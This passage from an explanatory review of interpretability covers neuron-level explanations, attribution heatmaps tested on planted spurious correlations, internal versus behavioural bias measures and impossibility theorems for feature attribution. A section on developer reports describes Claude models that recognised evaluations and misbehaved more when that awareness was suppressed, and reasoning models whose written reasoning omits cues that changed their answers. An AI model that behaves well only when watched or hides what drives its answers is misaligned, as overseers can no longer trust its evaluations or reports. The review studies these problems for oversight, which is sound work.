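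The criteria are disputed. Cammarata says the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. One of his examples is a neuron that responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which he sees as one job that grew. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Older image models may also be different. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that single neurons were a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, an early image classifier.

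Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool.

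That neuron has a clear function, but a monitor couldn't tell from its activity whether somebody was studying the Bible or breaking into an account. In Shone and Dunlap's tests on openly available models, neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Readable neurons are therefore most attractive as detectors when labels are scarce. An auditor can also check what each one responds to.

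Nanda also doubts that understanding neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete understanding of the model. In the example Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks. A score that adds up each neuron's risk separately would miss a danger that exists only in the combination.

### What developers have reported

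Anthropic has used internal measurements to check whether its models behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get a misleadingly good safety score. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report published with that model, describes an experiment that suppressed internal representations connected with being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This is causal evidence because the experiment changed the representations directly. It suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, but it doesn't provide a score for how safe the model is in use.

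Anthropic's researchers studied Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, with a pair of language models called a natural language autoencoder. One model describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. According to Munigety's review of this work, the descriptions revealed during pre-release audits that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested, though it had not written this down. The reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations of large models.

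These descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but they sometimes contain false claims about the text the model was processing, and further training didn't make such claims less frequent. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. A single mention of a test is therefore only a reason to investigate whether the model recognised that it was being tested. To show that this awareness affected behaviour, researchers would still have to intervene on the model's internal representations, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

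Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* also reported in April 2026 that representations of emotion concepts in Sonnet 4.5 causally influence its outputs. Whether that influence is harmful depends on what the model does as a result.

### Does the written reasoning mention the cue?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can score this as an explanation too. They add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C, and select the cases in which the model switches to C. The score is

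mention rate = (switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue) / (all switched answers)

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, measures how often a model's reasoning mentions a cue that changed its answer. If the cue changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25%. The average rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

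Models vary from one run to the next, so some answers would have switched without the cue, and the score needs a correction for chance. The standard is otherwise unusually clear, because the experiment shows that the cue changed the answer. Reasoning that omits the cue is therefore incomplete, and nobody has to judge what the model should have been thinking. A model with a high mention rate can still be unsafe, since it could openly report following a bad cue. If the rate is low, someone who checks only the written reasoning will miss many of the influences on the answer. Recent models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so such a score covers less of it.

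## Do the scores give the right answer when the truth is known?

When researchers plant a cue in a question, as in the tests of written reasoning, they know what changed the answer before they read any explanation. They can also plant a defect in a model by training it to depend on something irrelevant. They confirm from the model's behaviour that it does, then check whether the explanations reveal the defect. If an explanation method misses defects this crude, there is little reason to trust a score computed from it on a model whose defects are unknown. A method that finds them may still miss natural defects, which are usually subtler.

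### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a detailed test of this kind on images. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. They built such networks for three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages from infancy to post-puberty, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. For each defective network, they added an artefact (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

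They confirmed each defect with a number that involves no explanations:

spurious score = (images that move to the artefact's class once they carry the artefact) / (images that the network had placed in other classes)

Suppose a network places 1,000 untagged X-rays in classes other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag makes it label 900 of them as pre-puberty, its spurious score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as defective if it scored above 0.85, and as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class.

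They then made heatmaps with four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. They compared the heatmaps using three measures.

- **Known artefact.** The defective network gets an image with the artefact, and the researchers compare its heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the artefact. High similarity is good.
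- **Unknown artefact.** The defective and normal networks get the same images without the artefact. High similarity between their heatmaps is bad, because nothing would alert the engineer.
- **False alarm.** The normal network gets an image with the artefact, and the researchers compare its heatmap with the same ideal one. High similarity is bad, because the heatmap points to something the network hardly uses.

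Similarity here means the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows their results for hand X-rays.

| Method | Known tag | Known blur | Unknown tag | False alarm (tag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
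| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions can confirm a visible artefact the engineer already suspects, but not a blurred background, and that they don't reveal an artefact nobody suspects.

Even the success with known tags is doubtful, because normal networks produce similar heatmaps. For the plain gradient, the defective networks scored 0.65 and the normal ones 0.56. On the dog photographs, the defective networks scored 0.71 and the normal ones 0.76. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in a dog photograph would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it. Some of these false alarms may be partly accurate, since a spurious score below 0.1 shows only that the tag rarely changes a network's answer, and the tag could still affect the output.

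An engineer who already suspects the tag can also run a better test by pasting it onto other images and counting how many answers change, as the spurious score does. Explanations would be most useful for artefacts that nobody has thought of, so the result for unknown artefacts matters most.

### Concepts, training images and people

TCAV, the concept score described earlier, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it did poorly on the blur. When they tested only medically meaningful concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, the scores from defective and normal networks did not differ significantly. This doesn't show that the scores were the same, but it fits how TCAV works, since there is no obvious reason a test for "wrist" would react to a tag. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps did.

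The third kind of explanation ranks training images by influence, which is how much the network's error on a test image would change if it had trained without them. For a test image with the artefact, a defective network's most influential training images had the artefact more often than a normal network's did. But they also came from the correct class more often. A common quality measure counts that as a good sign, so the defective network could look more trustworthy than the normal one.

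Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only some participants about possible artefacts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Defective, no warning | Normal, warning | Defective, warning |
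|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who were warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the defective model, giving it a median rating of 2 on a five-point scale. They gave the normal model just 3, a difference of one point. Participants who weren't warned showed the same difference if they saw TCAV or SmoothGrad, and none if they saw only predictions. The explanations may therefore have helped them a little, though not enough for them to reject the defective model. The medians are too coarse to settle this.

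### How different are two normal networks?

The unknown-artefact figures don't clearly support the pessimistic conclusion. For three of the four methods, the similarity between heatmaps from defective and normal networks was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on Adebayo and colleagues' scale. Taken at face value, these figures mean the heatmaps looked quite different even on images without the tag.

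Whether that difference means anything depends on how similar the heatmaps of two normal networks are. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points end up with different weights, and their heatmaps can differ too. A similarity of 0.37 between a normal and a defective network would be clear evidence of a defect if two normal networks had a similarity of 0.9, but not if they also had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, so they could have made this comparison, but they don't report it.

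Guided backpropagation shows why the comparison matters. Its similarity of 0.75 is probably due more to the method than to the tag, even though it looks like the worst failure of the four. Earlier work, which Adebayo and colleagues cite, found that methods of this type produce much the same heatmap whatever the weights in a network's later layers, so the heatmaps from two normal networks would probably be similar too.

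Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, supply the missing comparison by training a classifier to do the engineer's job.

1. Train 100 defective and 100 normal networks, each from a different random start.
2. Use 70 of each kind to produce explanations, and train a classifier to tell which kind of network an explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind, using new images.

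The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on the unseen networks. It measures the quality of the explanation method rather than of any particular network. Guessing gives 0.5, and the classifier can beat that only if the defect changes the explanations in a way that can be distinguished from the ordinary variation between networks.

The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of each kind, the lowest average loss that any classifier could reach, measured in bits, is

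lowest loss = 1 − D(explanations from normal networks, explanations from defective networks)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if both kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations, and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues use accuracy because their classifiers were rarely good enough for the loss to be a reliable estimate of D.

To compare their score with the earlier measures, they created heatmaps of known quality. The ideal heatmaps highlighted the artefact for defective networks and the object for normal networks, except where a perfect method would do otherwise. The random heatmaps were pure noise.

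| Invented heatmaps | Explainer divergence score | Unknown-artefact similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| Ideal with added noise | 0.702 | 0.993 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.996 |

The divergence score falls to about 0.5 for random heatmaps, as it should. The similarity measure barely changes, and a reader couldn't tell from a value of 0.996 that the heatmaps were noise. Adebayo and colleagues had calculated that two random images have a similarity close to zero, so the two teams' figures are on different scales. The usual formula for structural similarity contains small constants that prevent division by zero, and when the heatmaps' values are much smaller than those constants, any two heatmaps score close to 1. The teams' results may therefore conflict because they scaled their heatmaps differently. Because the scales differ, readers can't carry labels such as "weak" and "high"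 over from one study to another.

### Can a classifier see what people miss?

Cardozo and colleagues then tested real explanation methods on two collections of computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The artefacts were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture. The table shows the results for integrated gradients on images without the artefact, which are what the engineer would be working with if nobody suspected it.

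| Artefact | dSprites, artefact's class | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, artefact's class | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier identified defective networks almost perfectly from pictures without the artefact, including pictures of shapes unrelated to the artefact. Rankings of influential training images also did well, scoring between 0.68 and 0.89 overall. Concept-based explanations scored lowest in most tests.

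People generally can't see these differences. Cardozo and colleagues note that heatmaps for the unrelated shapes contain no obvious sign a person could use. Their result is compatible with the study of 200 participants because the heatmaps contained information about the defect, but people looking at them one at a time couldn't extract it.

The classifier trained on 70 networks with the same artefact it was looking for, an advantage an auditor wouldn't have. Although the test images didn't contain the artefact, the classifier had already learned from networks that relied on it, whereas the engineer doesn't know about the hospital tag. A harder test would train the classifier on networks that rely on stripes and try it on networks that rely on squares. The classifier might also have learned to recognise any effect of the altered training data, whether or not the network's answers depended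 on the artefact. The shapes are also far simpler than X-rays.

### Newer planted defects

Both studies are from 2022 and used networks that are small by late-2026 standards. Several newer papers repeat parts of the design.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of the defect by training classifiers with a planted shortcut at four different rates, on a collection of faces and a collection of everyday scenes. The more often the shortcut appeared in training, the less accurate the classifiers were on clean images, and the less weight the paper's own attribution method gave to real concepts. The correlation between that weight and accuracy on clean images was 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes. Because the method measures reliance on real concepts, it can detect a problem without anyone naming the shortcut. But the test compares classifiers with one another, so a low weight in a single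 classifier would be hard to interpret without a healthy one for comparison.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) examines a case where the artefact is missing from the test image. A network learned to recognise sheep by a patch the researchers added to the training pictures, and it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM couldn't show the patch on those pictures because it wasn't there. The researchers instead traced each mistake to the training images that had influenced it most, and then to the parts of those images responsible, which led them to the patch. This method improves on looking only at test images, but it needs access to the training data and a mistake to start from, and a person still has to recognise the patch as irrelevant.

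Other methods look for patterns across a whole dataset. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes SpRAy, which groups the heatmaps of many images to find the strategies a model uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance over the whole dataset, and compares the rankings of three models with a permutation test. This statistical comparison partly provides the reference point that Adebayo and colleagues' similarity figures lacked.

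*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tests for false alarms by training models on the intended relationships and adding distractions only at test time. These distractions include a bright pixel in one corner and the word "peach" in 95% of the sentences with a particular label. An explanation that highlights "peach" may then be wrong about the model, which had no chance to learn the connection between the word and the label. The paper also presents a method that makes several kinds of explanation less vulnerable to such distractions.

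*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, starts with the classifier's behaviour instead. For each suspected cue, it finds training texts that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one that usually goes with it. For example, a film review classifier might treat a famous director's name as a sign of a good review. If it labels as positive 30% of 200 bad reviews with the name, but only 10% of 200 bad reviews without it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 5). Only cues that pass this screen go on to a more demanding test with altered texts. Like the spurious score, the screen needs no heatmap, but it can only check cues that have already been suggested.

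### Does bias inside a language model predict biased decisions?

Research on language has a parallel test. Researchers measure a bias in a model's internal representations, measure the same model's behaviour, and see whether the two rise and fall together. Much of this work began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. The standard measure of bias is WEAT, the word embedding association test. For a word w, it calculates

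s(w) = average similarity of w to male words − average similarity of w to female words

If "programmer" has an average similarity of 0.5 to male words and 0.3 to female words, its s is 0.2. If "nurse" has 0.2 and 0.5, its s is −0.3. WEAT takes the difference between the average s of two sets of words, here 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, and divides it by the standard deviation of s.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared WEAT scores with the behaviour of hundreds of models. They made embeddings more or less biased by changing the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They then used the embeddings in systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. No correlation held across tasks, languages and types of embedding, and some were negative. In one English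 hate-speech test, the two ways of changing the bias gave opposite correlations, which cancelled out when the researchers combined them.

The clearest positive correlation was in the pronoun task, where WEAT and the behaviour test both concerned jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that mismatched measures explained many of the failures. One WEAT word list, for example, measures whether embeddings associate men with mathematics and women with the arts, while the pronoun test measures whether a system expects doctors to be men. When they repeated the experiment with word lists taken from the behaviour tests, they found moderate to high correlations for pronouns but little or no correlation for hate speech, so mismatch was only part of the problem.

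### What a probe can and cannot predict

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) replaces word similarities with a probe that predicts gender from the activations of RoBERTa, an early language model. Its measure, compression, is higher when gender is easier to predict from the activations. Orgad et al. trained versions of RoBERTa on the pronoun task with different changes to the training data.

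| Training data | Compression | Accuracy gap (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.6 |
| Names removed | 2.07 | 7.3 |
| Gender-swapped copies added | 1.50 | 2.3 |
| Both changes | 1.54 | 2.4 |

The gap is the difference in performance between sentences that fit job stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. Across all training runs, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in this gap, against 25% for a version of WEAT adapted to language models. But the models fall into two clusters, those trained with gender-swapped copies and those trained without, so any internal measure that separated the clusters would also account for much of the variation.

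When the models predicted people's occupations from their biographies, compression accounted for 0.1% to 35% of the variation in nine measures of biased behaviour. One reason it did not account for more was that some models had improved only on the surface. Training on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation cut one measure of bias from 0.76 to 0.32, but compression hardly changed (4.12 against 3.57). When Orgad and colleagues then retrained only the final layer on the original, unbalanced data, the bias returned to 0.70. The probe's result had differed from the model's behaviour because the probe detected information that a new final layer could use again. This difference is a useful warning, rather than an error, for anyone who plans to adapt a model to another task.

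But high compression alone isn't evidence of bias. In the occupation task, a RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61, higher than the 4.12 of the model trained on the original data. Almost any network that processes a biography containing "she" encodes gender, so compression is useful mainly for comparing versions of a model.

The text used to measure the bias also matters. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) compared the occupation models' behaviour with compression measured on the pronoun test's sentences instead of on biographies. The relationship disappeared, with compression accounting for just 2.5% of the variation. An internal bias score measured on general sentences may therefore not show how biased a model is in a particular use, even when a score measured on text from that use would.

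Correlations do not show whether the internal bias causes the behaviour. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) provides some causal evidence, since changing the gender bias in a small language model's input embeddings also changed its bias in later tasks.

### Large language models

According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), later studies have tended to find weak links between internal and behavioural bias when developers fine-tune a model, and stronger ones when they only prompt it. Apple researchers Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues found a strong link in *Bias after Prompting* (2025). They measured how much more often a model associated each of 40 occupations with "he" than with "she", before and after adding prompts. The two sets of measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models.

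This is weak support for internal scores, because the "intrinsic" bias in this study comes from the model's next-word probabilities, so the researchers were comparing two outputs of the same model using the same measure. A high correlation also doesn't mean the amount of bias stayed the same. In the larger Llama 3 model, average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a simple prompt, but the occupations that leaned most towards men or women remained largely the same.

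Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, do measure activations. Fine-tuning can rearrange a model's internal space, so they describe each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed "anchor" sentences, which gives both versions of a model the same coordinates. In these coordinates, they compare sentences about a social group with positive and negative statements:

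B = average distance to negative statements − average distance to positive statements

ΔB = B after fine-tuning − B before

Suppose sentences about a group start at a distance of 1.2 from the negative statements and 1.0 from the positive ones, so B is 0.2. If fine-tuning changes the distances to 0.9 and 1.1, B becomes −0.2 and ΔB is −0.4, so the sentences have moved towards the negative statements.

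Jeliński and colleagues trained one version of each model on harmless data and another on harmful data, then blended the two in different proportions to get seven versions. In 15 of 18 settings, ΔB correlated significantly with the change in biased output. The strongest correlation was −0.84, for a Llama model. The sign is negative because a fall in B means more bias. For Gemma, the smallest of the three models, the correlations ranged from −0.04 to −0.37.

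The design made success easier because all the versions lie on a line from harmless to harmful. Any measure of how far a model had moved along that line would track the bias to some extent. A measure of only the size of the change in activations, not its direction, detected the more biased Llama versions with an AUC of 0.864 on one benchmark. ΔB reached 0.964 in the same comparison, so the direction adds information, but less than the correlation of −0.84 alone might suggest. Jeliński and colleagues note that ΔB can't certify a single model as unbiased, and that they haven't shown whether it works for fine-tuning that goes wrong by accident.

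### Different models, different uses of the same association

Measures that work for versions of one model may fail for unrelated models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that suggest different social classes. To measure association, the study gave each model only a surname and had it divide 100 points of probability among universities or schools of different status. To measure behaviour, it gave the models applications that differed only in the name, for jobs, academic places, fellowships and legal aid.

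Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 points more likely to be high-status than common ones, but its decisions were practically the same for both. Llama 4 Maverick's difference was just 7 points, yet it was the only model with a statistically significant preference for elite names, though a small one (about a tenth of a standard deviation). Across all eight models, the correlation between associating elite names with high status and preferring them was 0.20.

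This result casts doubt on using a model's associations to predict biased behaviour, but doesn't rule it out. With eight models, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.8. Most of the models showed almost no preference, so there was little biased behaviour to predict. The main tests also gave the models explicit criteria, so a surname may have mattered less than it would with a vaguer request. The associations came from the models' answers to forced questions, not from their activations. Still, the contrast between Gemini and Llama shows that stereotyped associations don't always lead to biased behaviour. Developers may have trained some models not to act on such associations without removing them.

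An earlier study by Cao and colleagues also compared different models. It tested 19, none of them debiased, and found little transfer from internal to behavioural bias. Sivakumar and colleagues attribute this result to mismatched measures and noisy data. Internal measures have succeeded most clearly in studies that compared versions of one model, used internal and behavioural measures of the same bias, and included versions whose behaviour differed. But Katô and Miyao's hate-speech tests met all three conditions and still found little correlation.

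## What can be proved about the limits of these scores?

A proof can cover every model of a given kind, not just the models that researchers built with planted defects for testing. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for common questions about how a model behaves near a particular input, no way of reading the attributions from SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods is guaranteed to beat guessing. An explanation-derived score is one way of reading attributions, so this limit applies to any score used to answer such a question from one person's attributions.

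### The theorem

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions for an input x add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline x′ (or its average output, if the baseline is a set of inputs):

Σⱼ φⱼ(x; f) = f(x) − f(x′)

A method is linear if the attributions for a combination of two models are the same combination of their separate attributions, for any number λ:

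φ(x; f + λg) = φ(x; f) + λ × φ(x; g)

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions for one input and chooses between two statements about how the model behaves near that input, such as "a small increase in this feature raises the output" and "a small increase lowers it". A rejected applicant faces this choice when deciding which way to change a feature. A test is any rule, including a randomized one, that turns attributions into an answer. Its sensitivity is the probability that it answers "raises" when that is true, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "lowers" when that is true. Each is measured on the model where the rule does worst.

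Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "raises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on the attributions alone can do better:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

This assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that bend between the baseline and the input, as neural networks easily can. It also assumes that the baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood of the input that the question is about.

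### Two models with the same attribution

An example with a single feature t shows why the theorem holds. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The straight model outputs t. The peaked model rises as 4t until t reaches 0.5, then falls as 3 − 2t.

| t | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Peaked model | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for both models. Integrated gradients computes this by adding up slopes along the path. For the peaked model, the slope is 4 for half of the path and −2 for the other half, and 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Yet near the input, a small increase in t raises the straight model's output and lowers the peaked model's.

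A user who reads a positive attribution as "raises" is right about the straight model and wrong about the peaked one, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. A subtler rule can't help, because the number is the same for both models, so the rule must give the same answer, or the same probability of each answer, for both.

The example depends on both assumptions. If the user knew that the model was a straight line, they could rule out the peaked model and answer the question from the attribution. If the baseline were 0.95, inside the neighbourhood, the attributions would be 0.05 and −0.1, and their signs would give the right answers.

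The argument extends to models with many features. Suppose a model adds up a separate function of each feature. Because SHAP and integrated gradients are linear, they give each function the same attribution it would get as a one-feature model, and any of these functions could have a hidden peak.

### What a zero for a protected attribute means

For the same reason, an auditor who finds that a protected attribute has an attribution of zero can't conclude that the model ignores it. Suppose a lender's score includes a term for age that rises by 0.02 a year from 40 to 50 and then falls by 0.02 a year. If the baseline is a 40-year-old, a 60-year-old correctly gets an attribution of zero for age, because the two ages have the same effect on the score. But the 60-year-old scores 0.2 less than an otherwise identical 50-year-old, and will lose another 0.02 next year.

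A binary attribute has no neighbourhood, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but an interaction can produce a misleading zero here too. For example, a lender's score might depend on income and group as follows, with all four kinds of applicant equally common.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Low income | −1.5 | 1.5 |

For a high-income applicant in group 1, SHAP gives group an attribution of zero, although switching the applicant's group would lower the score by 1. The average score is 0. Learning the group first lowers the expected score to −0.5, the average of the group 1 column. Learning the group after the income raises the expected score from 0 to 0.5. SHAP averages these two changes, −0.5 and +0.5, to get zero.

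An auditor who checked the attributions for every applicant would notice a problem with this lender, because the group feature gets an attribution of −1 or +1 for low-income applicants. The zero attribution misleads only someone who uses it to judge how the lender treated a particular high-income applicant.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For the two one-feature models, running each at 0.9 and 1.1 is enough to see which one rises. They report that this approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. The theorem doesn't show that networks trained on real data have hidden peaks where users need answers.

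Barach's hiring audit and the test that changed a robbery victim's occupation already work this way.

The number of model runs an auditor needs depends on the question. To learn whether a lender's model uses recorded sex directly, an auditor can run it twice for each of 300 randomly chosen applicants, once with each value. If no score changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that changing recorded sex would change the scores of fewer than about 1% of applicants. Questions about many features at once can take far more runs. Testing every combination of five values for each of ten features takes nearly 10 million. Random sampling takes fewer but can miss rare behaviour. If a model behaves unexpectedly on 1% of the inputs in a neighbourhood, 100 random queries have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 have a 5% chance.

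Querying also requires the auditor to know what to ask. Attributions can still help by suggesting which features to vary, provided the auditor then varies them. Some artificial inputs are also hard to interpret, because an applicant's other details may make little sense with a different age or sex.

### Where attributions can still work

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is constant between the baseline and the input. Each attribution is weight × (value − baseline), so dividing it by the known difference gives the weight. The best evidence for GPF_FAE, the fairness score computed from matched pairs, came from logistic regressions. Their outputs always move in one direction as a feature increases, so this evidence doesn't show that the score works for a neural network.

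Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, investigated which other restrictions help. They imagine a user who knows what class of models a decision came from and the output for one person. The user rules out every model that would have given a different output, then receives an explanation and rules out every model that would have given a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set of models is less complex than the set before the explanation. They measure a set's complexity by how closely, on average, its best-fitting model matches random labels.

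By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the user knows the tree is shallow. Counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if there is a limit on how fast its output can change.

Gradients follow the same pattern. In the one-feature example, the gradient at the input is 1 for the straight model and −2 for the peaked one, so we can use it to answer the question that we couldn't answer with the attributions. But if a model outputs t + 0.001 × sin(5000t), its output never differs from t by more than 0.001, while its gradient swings between −4 and 6. The gradient at one point is then almost useless for predicting how a noticeable change in t would affect the output. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative when both the slope and the curvature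 are limited.

Complete attributions also become informative about the slope at the input if the model's curvature is limited. Suppose the slope of a one-feature model can change by at most 1 for each unit of t. An attribution of 1 means that the average slope between 0 and 1 is 1, so the slope at the input must be between 0.5 and 1.5, and a small increase must raise the output. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a general result of this kind for smooth models. If a method is complete and linear, assigns zero to features the model ignores, and doesn't react sharply to small changes in the model, its attributions equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus an error at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature.

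Günther and colleagues conclude that a developer who explains a decision should also disclose how simple or robust the model is, or guarantee that the explanation holds for a whole region around the person. Without either, they consider current methods of explaining single decisions meaningless, and they doubt that these methods could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

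That conclusion is too strong for some uses. A rejected applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough learns something true and useful, even if it barely narrows down what the model might do to other people. The conclusion is more convincing for audits, where the aim is to learn about the model. An auditor who reports a score derived from explanations of a large network should therefore state which limits the network is known to satisfy and how they were checked.

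### Questions about the whole population

The theorem concerns a single input, but many explanation-derived scores combine attributions for many people. Using more inputs can provide information that a single input doesn't. For example, at t = 0.9 the straight model gets an attribution of 0.9 and the peaked model gets 1.2. Comparing these with the attributions at t = 1 shows which model's output is rising.

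An auditor who averages a protected attribute's absolute SHAP values over many people and gets zero still can't always conclude that the model ignores the attribute. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) showed that with the interventional version of SHAP, a feature can have a value of exactly zero for every real case even though the model depends on it. This can happen because the calculation also runs the model on combinations of features that never occur together, and the feature's effect there can offset its effect on real people.

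Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the inference becomes valid if the cases to explain include every combination of values that the features can take individually. A feature's SHAP value is zero for all these combinations if and only if the model ignores that feature on all of them. In practice, the auditor shuffles each column of the data independently, so that one person's income may appear with another's age, and averages the absolute SHAP values over the shuffled rows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also show that a small average means the feature has little effect on the model's output over these combinations, and that a version of this result holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation of SHAP.

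This gives auditors a mathematically sound test for direct use of a protected attribute. A high average is harder to interpret than a low one, because shuffling can produce impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the attribute may matter only in those cases. The test also can't rule out that a model uses proxies for the attribute.

### Replies to the theorem

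One objection to proofs of this kind is that they rely on artificial models. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, respond to a similar criticism of earlier examples in which SHAP misled users. They show that arbitrarily many such examples exist among Boolean classifiers, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, so the failures are not just a few isolated cases. But these examples could still be a small share of all models, so an auditor can't infer from them how often SHAP will mislead on models that people train and use.

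Other researchers have tried to avoid the theorem by giving up one of its two properties. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents an attribution method whose scores for the parts of an input don't have to add up to the model's prediction. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also drop completeness but keep linearity. They start with simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, decide what the attributions for those should be, and build up to complex models by addition. One natural choice gives each feature the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary.

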